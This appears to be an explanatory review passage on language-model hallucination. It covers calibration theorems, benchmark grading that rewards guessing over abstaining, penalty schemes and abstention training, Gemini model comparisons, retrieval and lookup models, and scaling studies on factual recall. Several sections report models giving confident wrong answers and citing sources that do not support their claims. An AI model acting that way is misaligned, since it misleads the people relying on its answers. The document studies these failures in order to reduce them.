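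The most detailed version of this view comes from Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and their coauthors. They prove that pretraining alone produces a model that makes things up, and they argue that it keeps doing so because of how models are usually graded. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) presents the argument to general readers.

### Why a base model makes things up

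A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that predicts text well must produce some false statements, even if everything in its training data is true.

The proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up in real text about that often.

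One of their examples is a post about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. Suppose the training data never mentioned half of the lunches people will write about in future. A calibrated model then has to spread half of its probability for such posts over lunches it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of those really happened, and plausible inventions vastly outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that half goes to false statements.

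Nobody can count the facts that are missing from a training set, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share. If half of the items in a sample appear exactly once, the chance that the next item will be new is about one half. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound uses this estimate. With probability of at least 99%,

false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

The left side is the share of the model's statements that are false. M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of training documents. F is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, and H is the number of possible false statements of that kind, so F/H is tiny for facts about something like lunches.

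The bound assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the result with weaker assumptions becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship empirically and found that the exact coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data, so they studied only the direction of the effects. The theorem explains why base models invent facts, but it doesn't precisely predict how often a commercial model will.

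### From generating to classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) covers questions and the option of saying "I don't know", which the first theorem didn't. It starts from the idea that producing only valid statements is harder than recognizing which statements are valid.

Imagine a test in which half of the items come from real, error-free text and half are plausible errors picked at random. The task is to mark each item as valid or not. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let E be the number of possible errors and V the number of valid statements, and let the model mark an item as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

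rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − V/E − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. One is to accept a false statement, which the model does when it gives the statement a probability above 1/E. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so accepting one adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated errors as to the error rate on the test.

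The model may also reject a valid statement. Valid statements make up only half of the test, so the rejected ones are twice as large a share of real text as of the test. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they appear in real text, to within δ. At most V of these statements are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so together they make up at most V/E of the model's output, and the other low-probability statements it generates are false.

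The miscalibration term, δ, is small because training reduces the loss. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss under this scaling, so it is zero once training has reached a minimum. Reducing the average loss thus pushes a base model towards calibration, and a calibrated model has to generate errors about anything it can't learn.

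Birthdays are their main example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern in other text reveals which is right. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts. Kalai was born in the autumn, and none of the three dates was close. For facts like these the bound becomes

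error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that are the only mention of a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues summarize it by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That holds only for large samples. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the formula gives 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for a million.

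The share s is also a share of mentions, not of people. If 1,000 birthday mentions include 800 about 40 celebrities and 200 about people who appear once each, then s is 20%, although five in six of the people appear only once. The bound assumes users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Users who ask more often about obscure people would get more wrong answers.

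This error floor applies to any model size and any training method, so no split of a compute budget can remove it. More text doesn't necessarily lower it either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many long-tailed collections, a constant fraction of items appear exactly once, however large the collection grows.

However, the floor accounts for far fewer errors than models make. It comes from facts that the training text never stated, while the small models in Lu and Zhang's experiments rarely learned facts they had seen as many as eight times in web text. Models also became notorious for inventing the titles of books and articles, though Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for them to do so, since most titles appear on several web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, and Kalai and colleagues discuss errors from models that represent their subject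 poorly. Model size and training data can affect both capacity and representation, so the pretraining recipe could still matter a good deal under this theory.

The theorem also doesn't rule out reducing hallucination in post-training. Kalai and colleagues observe that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because ordinary text isn't mostly people admitting ignorance. Post-training is partly meant to make a model depart from its training text in this way. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely.

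### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If post-training can teach a model to abstain, something else must explain why confident errors persist. Kalai and colleagues blame grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

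"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance might score below an answer rated fair despite factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess. This is an argument about incentives, and no experiment has yet isolated how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from this selection.

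Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show the effect on rankings in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*. They tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, then repeated the test with an instruction to make a best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
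| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first round, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. The second round shows that GPT-5-mini could have given slightly more correct answers in the first. By abstaining there, it gave 5.8 fewer correct answers and 55.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so it avoided nearly ten wrong answers for each correct one it lost.

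### The penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q)L

from answering. This is above zero when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

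L = t/(1 − t).

The table gives the penalty for three thresholds and the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence. A negative score means the model should abstain.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Score at 60% confidence | Score at 80% confidence | Score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

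(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.) The formula can also convert a penalty into a threshold. The imaginary Models A and B tied when a wrong answer did about 0.65 times as much harm as a right answer did good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 39%.

School exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could kill someone, and a model can't determine how confident it should be before answering unless the instructions specify this. A hidden penalty favors whichever model happens to have the right degree of caution. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors could do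 serious harm.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, with the penalty written into each question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

### Whether models can tell what they don't know

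A penalty helps only if a model has some usable sign that it doesn't know the answer. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave suggest that inconsistency could be one, since a model that has learned a date should give the same date each time. Kalai and colleagues tried this signal on the same four models. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. Otherwise the model abstained.

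The results below are for questions that didn't mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy scores with and without a one-point deduction for each error.

| | Correct, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check | Wrong answers avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 4.3 |
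| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 3.3 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also removed a noticeable number of correct answers. Even for Gemini, which had the least favorable trade-off, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The check involved no training. The models already contained information about which of their answers were unreliable, but they didn't use it when they answered normally.

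### Rewarding abstention in post-training

Several groups have tried to train that caution into the model. They usually use reinforcement learning with a three-way reward, such as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

*TruthRL* (2025) explains why this changes behavior. Its training method samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a right-or-wrong reward scores them all the same and the model learns nothing from the question, whereas a three-way reward favors the abstentions. If the group contains a correct answer, the abstentions score lower than it does and become less common. Over many questions, the model learns to abstain mainly on those it never answers correctly. In the experiments, right-or-wrong rewards drove abstention to nearly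 zero early in training, while the three-way reward kept it at a meaningful level.

How much this reduces errors depends on the reward. *TIAR* (2026) reports that a three-way reward from Wei and colleagues (2025) reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and errors. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

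The loss can be greater if the reward is badly set. According to *KARL* (2026), early in training most of the groups that influence abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Rewarding abstentions even slightly more than wrong answers then pushes the model towards abstaining on almost everything. It stops trying questions it could have learned to answer, and its accuracy stalls or falls. *KARL* calls this an abstention trap and proposes a reward that accounts for the limits of the model's knowledge.

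Longer answers need a different reward, because a biography can be mostly right and still contain an invented date. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) checked each response against retrieved documents and penalized it if anything in it was incorrect. This method produced the lowest hallucination rates of those compared, and the models began to express uncertainty about particular people or facts. Rewarding whatever a general-purpose judging model preferred raised the hallucination rate in long answers to 65.4%. Post-training can therefore make reliability better or worse, which supports the view that much of it is decided at that stage.

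Teaching a model to follow a stated threshold has proved harder than teaching it to abstain at all. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave their model the instruction with the t/(1 − t) penalty and drew a new t between 0 and 1 for each training question. Errors fell during training, but the model refused about as often whatever the threshold.

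The reward may partly explain this. *TIAR* describes the reward for abstaining as 2t − 1, where t is the threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the expected reward for answering is 2q − 1, where q is the probability of being correct, so answering is best when q exceeds t, as intended. But the reward for abstaining averages zero over all thresholds, so a model that ignored t could still do fairly well by answering whenever it was more than 50% confident. It would also make fewer errors than one that always guessed.

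*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses the same problem. It argues that fixed rewards train a single level of risk tolerance into the model, so it can't adapt to users who need more or less caution. Its method, RLEC, trains models to adjust their decisions to the confidence target in the prompt. Other approaches have the model report a confidence score, but then someone has to supply a rule for turning the score into a decision.

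### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

The clearest example from released models is a pair from Google. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Artificial Analysis' test of difficult factual questions when it came out. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the lead mainly to the model's accuracy, which was 14 points above that of the previous best model, Grok 4. When Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

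Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about as accurate but had a much lower hallucination rate. In results that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026, the older model answered 55.9% of the questions correctly and the newer one 55.3%. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Claims Benchmark Supremacy*, from gentic.news, reported that the hallucination rate fell 38 points, from 88% to 50%. The March results put the older model's rate at 91%, which makes the fall about 41 points.

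The March figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions asked, down from about 40, while correct answers fell by less than one. It avoided more than 25 errors for each correct answer it lost, which is an unusually good ratio. The consistency check avoided two to four errors per correct answer lost across the four models in the *Nature* experiment, and GPT-5-mini's abstentions avoided ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be very good at identifying questions it would get wrong. It may also have learned some new facts, which would have offset some of the correct answers it lost by abstaining.

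Google hasn't published enough to settle this. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Google did not disclose details including the parameter count, architecture details and training methods. Google did describe reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, but it hasn't said whether that training rewarded abstention or whether the two models share the same pretraining. Their nearly equal accuracy is consistent with a change made entirely in post-training, but also with a new base model or a checking step when the model answers. The comparison does show that a lab can almost halve a leading model's factual errors without raising its recall.

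### What abstention can't supply

Opponents of this view reply that abstention removes errors but adds no facts. A person who asks about a county's filing deadline is better off with "I don't know" than with an invented date, but she still doesn't have the deadline. Adding missing facts in post-training isn't easy either. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that training a finished model on new information can lower hallucination rates at first and then raise them.

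Poor recall also makes it harder for a model to avoid errors by abstaining. Suppose one model has learned the answers to 70 of 100 questions and another to 40, and each would get the rest wrong if it guessed. To make no more than five errors, the first model has to abstain on 25 questions and the second on 55. The second must also be better at identifying the questions it would get wrong, because it has to catch 92% of them, compared with 83% for the first.

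Real models catch fewer than that and also withhold some correct answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's abstentions removed about 73% of the errors it made when told to guess, along with 27% of its correct answers. If both imaginary models abstained at these rates, the first would give 51 correct answers and 8 wrong, and the second 29 correct and 16 wrong. With equally good post-training, the model that had learned less would make twice as many errors.

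*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found higher hallucination rates in the small Qwen3-4B and linked them to earlier evidence that smaller models retain less factual knowledge. Developers can compensate by training the model to be more cautious, but it then leaves more questions unanswered. Answering them requires either better recall or a source outside the model.

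## The case that rare facts belong outside the model

People who hold the third view think most rare facts should stay in documents and databases, where a model can look them up. A model that never learned a county's filing deadline, for example, can find it when someone asks, which is more useful than admitting it doesn't know. They think parameters are better used for grammar, reasoning and common knowledge, which help with nearly every sentence. Training for low average loss already pushes a model roughly toward this use of its parameters, so they see its weak recall of rare facts as a sensible division of labor between the model and outside sources.

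A model also usually needs many exposures to learn a fact, whereas a database stores it after one. An editor can correct a database entry in seconds and see which document it came from. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that some of what a model learns from a sentence is more general than the rest. A sentence about Napoleon's birth can teach a model that a person has a birth date, a birthplace and a mother, which helps with sentences about anyone, but the exact date, August 15, 1769, helps with almost nothing else.

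*VectraYX-Nano* (2026), which describes a tiny Spanish-language model for cybersecurity analysts, lists three conditions that favor looking facts up over storing them in the model: the facts change faster than developers can retrain the model, a small set of tools covers the queries, and wrong answers have serious consequences. Newly discovered software flaws meet all three. A general chatbot is less likely to meet the second, because its users ask about so many subjects.

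### How retrieval works and where it fails

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before users ask any questions, a developer splits a collection of documents into passages. A separate model converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages about similar things get similar lists. The system then answers each question in four steps.

1. The system forms a query, either from the question as it stands or from the model's rewording of it. If the user got a name wrong, the query may repeat the mistake.
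2. It searches the collection for the few passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. These may be on the right topic and still lack the answer, or they may concern something else with the same name.
3. It inserts the passages into the model's input next to the question. They take up room there, and irrelevant ones can distract the model.
4. The model writes an answer from the combined text. It may misread a passage or add details that the passage doesn't support.

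*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a DeepLearning.AI article about a February 2026 test on BBC News questions, points out that a failure at any step of web retrieval carries through to the answer. For instance, a model poorly trained in Hindi won't extract the right fact from a Hindi page even if the search finds the page. Many chatbots also decide whether to search, so they can fail by not searching at all.

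### How much training text a store replaces

A developer can train a model on a given piece of text or put the text in a searchable store. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave the models stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source and retrieved five passages for each question. The store held text the model hadn't seen in training in the main experiment, and part of the model's training text in a second one.

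Their main measure was the loss on the correct answer to each benchmark question. They fitted it with

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹),

where R is the number of tokens in the store and P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, which has the same form as the Chinchilla formula. Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less training text per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On SimpleQA, δ was 0.81 and ζ was 0.39. A model ten times as large would therefore get only 15% of the gain at the same number of tokens per parameter, and one trained on ten times as much text would get 41%. The formula predicted the results of runs left out of the fit with an average error of 6.3%.

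A small store provided most of the gain. With one stored token per parameter, the models typically reached 91% of the largest gain observed. For the three largest models, storing text they had already trained on gave 72% to 92% of the gain from storing unseen text. This fits the evidence that models learn slowly from their training text.

But both findings probably have more to do with topics than with rare facts. A fact that appears once per 100 billion tokens has about a 1% chance of being in a random store of 1 billion tokens and an 18% chance of being in one of 20 billion. If such facts had produced most of the gain, the gain should have kept growing as the store did. Singh and colleagues also inspected the retrieved passages and found that they often matched the topic of a factual question without containing the answer. One clear success involved a fact that is hardly rare, the year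 when someone was last on the moon. Passages about the Apollo program changed a model's answer from "200 years ago" to 1972.

To compare the store with more training, they calculated how much extra training text a model without retrieval would need to reach the same loss. The break-even point was about five training tokens per parameter. At higher ratios, including Chinchilla's 20, each stored token replaced more than one training token. On Natural Questions, a stored token replaced 0.23 training tokens at a ratio of 1, 2.7 at 10 and 13.6 at 100.

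Those rising figures partly reflect how little further training achieves near the flat end of a loss curve, where even a tiny improvement is equivalent to a lot of extra text. The absolute gain per billion stored tokens shrank as the models grew and had largely leveled off at 3 billion parameters. Retrieval also did almost nothing for arithmetic word problems, for which the search tended to return worksheets and product listings.

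The pattern reverses when the measure is accuracy instead of loss. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. One possible reason is that a passage on the right topic makes several of the options more plausible, and choosing between them takes a more capable model. Singh and colleagues couldn't fit accuracy on SimpleQA or Natural Questions because it hardly varied between runs. Their study is therefore good evidence that retrieval can replace training text for reducing loss, but it provides little evidence about how many more rare facts a model gets right.

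### Models trained to leave facts out

A more direct test is to train a model from the start to look facts up. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then used these examples to train a smaller model, which marked the rest of a 3-billion-token Wikipedia collection. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and August 15, 1769. In the training text, a database lookup precedes each value, but the loss excludes the value. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for memorizing the value, and the model learns to look it up instead. Average loss gives a rare fact very little weight, and this method deliberately reduces that weight to zero.

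The model with the database has 382 million parameters. A reference source supported 31.9% of the statements in the biographies it wrote, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The database therefore made up for most of an eighteenfold difference in size, at least on the kind of facts found in Wikipedia.

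The rigid format limited what the database could hold. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced that format with short pieces of ordinary text. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special marker, and the system uses the model's internal state at that marker instead of a written query. Training pushed this state towards the one the model produces for a question with the same answer. The larger model had 360 million parameters and trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, with a database of about 240 million Wikipedia entries.

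The table compares it with an ordinary model of the same size, with and without RAG. PopQA here covers only obscure subjects, SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and T-REx tests whether a model can complete factual sentences.

| Correct answers | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
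| Lookup model | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Lookup model with RAG | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |
| Lookup model, database off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 33.3% |

The lookup model did better than RAG on the obscure and difficult questions and worse on the other two sets. The RAG system was fairly basic, with keyword search over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so a better one might close the gap. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens, scored only 2.1% on SimpleQA Verified. A database helped far more on these questions than nearly five times the parameters and over a hundred times the training text.

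As the last row shows, the lookup model without its database scored lower than the ordinary one on every test of factual knowledge. Its general language ability didn't suffer, averaging 55.1% on five standard tests against the ordinary model's 55.0%. Feldman and colleagues trained only two sizes, too few to show whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes when the loss excludes facts. It could well change, since the loss then measures something different.

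They also traced the lookup model's errors in a sample of 100 PopQA questions, of which it got 45 wrong. In 32 of these, the lookup returned something that didn't contain the answer, and in 12 the model never looked up the right fact. It misused a correct result only once. Asked who wrote *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's novel.

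### What search does for commercial models

Results from commercial models support this view for short questions. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on one set of questions without tools and on another with a search tool. Scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% without tools, but only from 60.0% to 83.8% with search. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% without tools and 67.9% with search, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. Because the questions differ, the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search helped. But the scores suggest that weak recall is a modest handicap once a model can search. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.5 across the 15 models, and about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, which came first on both sets.

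By 2025, models with web search had little room left to improve on SimpleQA. GPT-5 with web access scored 95.1%, and about 3% of the benchmark's answers are thought to be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a harder test, built from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge finds the source, reads it in full and decides whether it supports the claim.

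*HalluHard* defines its hallucination rate as the share of checkable claims whose cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support them, so a true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. For programming, the rate is the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or similar element. Neither definition matches the one used for Models A and B.

| Failures without search → with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
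|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2, though the rate rose slightly in two of the eight cases. Invented sources made up a minority of the remaining errors. On research questions, search reduced bad references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source didn't support fell to 29.5% for Opus but only to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from their search results, and that GPT cited research papers more often while Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been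 describing papers it had found but couldn't read, a problem that better tools could fix.

The lookup model, by contrast, almost never misused a correct result. Its database returned the answer itself in a few words. A search engine returns whole documents, so the model still has to find the relevant sentence and keep to it. The newest models may do both better than these two, which date from late 2025.

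### Knowing when to search

The most serious objection is that a model has to know something about a subject to recognize that it should search. Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave traces in the training text, which make a guess more likely. If so, a model is most likely to skip a search it needs when it has half learned a fact, and training for low average loss leaves many facts half learned.

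One reply is to search before every answer. When Feldman and colleagues forced the lookup, the score on SimpleQA Verified rose from 21.7% to 27.6%. But on PopQA, forced lookups corrected 101 answers and made 63 right answers wrong.

Searching can also make a model less likely to abstain. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. With a search tool, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper gives these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.) Hermes3-3B, a small model, dropped from 60.8% correct abstentions to 27.5%, whereas the much larger Kimi-K2 didn't get worse. Models abstained more reliably when a retrieved passage stated that the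 answer was unknown or the premise false, but people rarely write such passages.

The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used for abstention might take less compute as a trigger for search. The model would answer each question twice and search only when the two answers disagreed. This check would still miss questions on which the model repeats the same mistake.

### Long answers, cost and delay

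Looking up one fact is easy, but a long answer contains many. Ten of the research answers in *HalluHard* together contained more than 120 checkable claims, or about 12 each. Even if every claim had only a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 11% of such answers would contain an error. Two graduate students needed around ten hours to extract and check the claims in those ten answers by hand.

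Software can do much of this work. The automated judge in *HalluHard* runs up to five rounds of searching per claim. In 88% of cases, its verdict on whether a source supported a claim matched the human one. The search fees were about a cent per answer, plus the cost of the small model that did the reading. A developer could run a similar check before showing an answer to the user, if the user can wait. The lookup model avoids a separate check by fetching each fact as it writes. It forms a query in 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for a version that writes out its questions, though neither figure includes the database search.

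Ordinary search tools cost more. Xie and colleagues calculated the cost per correct response, including generated tokens, input tokens and search fees, and found that it doubled on average when models could search. OpenAI's o4-mini stopped gaining accuracy after about seven searches, but its costs kept rising up to the limit of nineteen.

Retrieval can use more compute per question than a bigger model. In Singh and colleagues' setup, it added about 3 × 10¹³ operations per question for the 3-billion-parameter model, mostly to read the five passages. After about 45 million questions, that would equal the compute used in the model's largest pretraining run. Doubling the model's size would add 6 billion operations per token, or about 1.4 × 10¹² for a question and answer totaling 230 tokens, which is less than a twentieth of what retrieval added.

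Extra parameters may still not contain the answer. In tests by Feldman and colleagues, an off-the-shelf model with 360 million parameters scored 1.4% on SimpleQA Verified, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 2.1%. Adding RAG to the smaller model raised its score to 17.9%. The largest commercial models recall far more than either, so they can answer many more questions without a search.

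## How far the best model for facts is from the best model for loss

If average loss gives too little weight to rare facts, the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss may not give the best recall. Researchers can check this by plotting two IsoFLOP curves from the same models, one for average loss and one for error on factual questions, and comparing the model sizes where each curve is lowest. The most direct study of this kind found that factual questions favor larger models trained on less text, probably by tens of percent at most. Studies that reported far larger figures measured different things.

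### Knowledge and code at nine budgets

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. They tested the models on factual questions and on code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

They used 19 test sets, nine for knowledge and ten for code. The knowledge questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and MMLU. SQuAD normally supplies a passage that contains the answer, but they removed it so that the models had to rely on what they had learned. From MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they kept only subjects that mainly test knowledge. They looked for patterns in one group of test sets, the hypothesis split, and then checked them on a held-out split they hadn't yet examined, which makes a chance pattern in noisy curves less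 likely.

The best model size for each test set and compute budget was the minimum of a parabola fitted to the loss on the correct answer at different model sizes. For all nine knowledge sets, this size was larger than the one given by the scaling law for Meta's Llama 3 at the same budget. For all ten code sets, it was smaller. The gap for knowledge was widest at the lower budgets.

The difference between knowledge and code is better established than the difference between knowledge and average loss. Meta hasn't released the validation text behind the Llama 3 law, so Roberts and colleagues took their baseline from the law's published constants. Czech and colleagues found that the parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens for Llama 3. If the baseline shares that error, its models are too small, which would exaggerate how much larger the best models for knowledge questions are.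 But a faulty baseline would shift the results for knowledge and code equally, so it can't explain the gap between them.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, provide independent support. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that memorization tasks benefited from more parameters, while reasoning tasks did best near 20 tokens per parameter and got worse when the ratio was too low.

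### Changing the mix of training text

The standard training mix in Roberts and colleagues' experiments was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. Code might have favored more data only because it made up less of the mix. To test this, they trained more models at the smallest budget, varying the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 82%.

The best model for each skill became larger as the share of relevant text rose. A model that gets more relevant examples per token can learn enough from fewer tokens, which leaves more compute for parameters. But the data mix explains only part of the difference between knowledge and code. When the two had equal shares, the best model for knowledge was still larger, and it grew faster as the share of relevant text rose. The researchers suggest that facts take more capacity to store because they are harder to compress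 than code.

This experiment suggests that rare facts may favor a smaller model and more data, contrary to the main result for the average knowledge question. The smaller a skill's share of the text was, the more it benefited from a smaller model and more data, and a rare fact makes up a tiny share. However, applying that trend to rare facts is a large extrapolation, from a fifth of the text to a few sentences in a trillion tokens.

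In the same experiments, however, coding tests that covered more programming languages, and therefore rarer ones, favored larger models. Roberts and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to compress languages that are rare in their training data, though they couldn't check this rigorously on the held-out tests. It is therefore unclear whether rare facts favor a larger or a smaller model.

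The knowledge tests can't settle this. Most of the facts in TriviaQA, for example, aren't especially rare by Kandpal and colleagues' count.

### What the 10%, 30% and 50% figures measure

The study's best-known numbers measure how much the best model size changes with the validation text. Roberts and colleagues measured loss on two collections of web pages, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and on The Stack, a collection of code. With the standard training mix, the best model size differed by more than 30% between validation sets at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at each of the three largest budgets. The best size was larger for the web collections than for code.

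The gap reached almost 50% for some knowledge-heavy training mixes at the smallest budget, the only one at which the mix varied. The paper's introduction attributes the 50% to changing the training mix, but its conclusion attributes it to the choice of validation set. In the plotted results, the best model size on web text exceeds the best size on The Stack by up to that amount.

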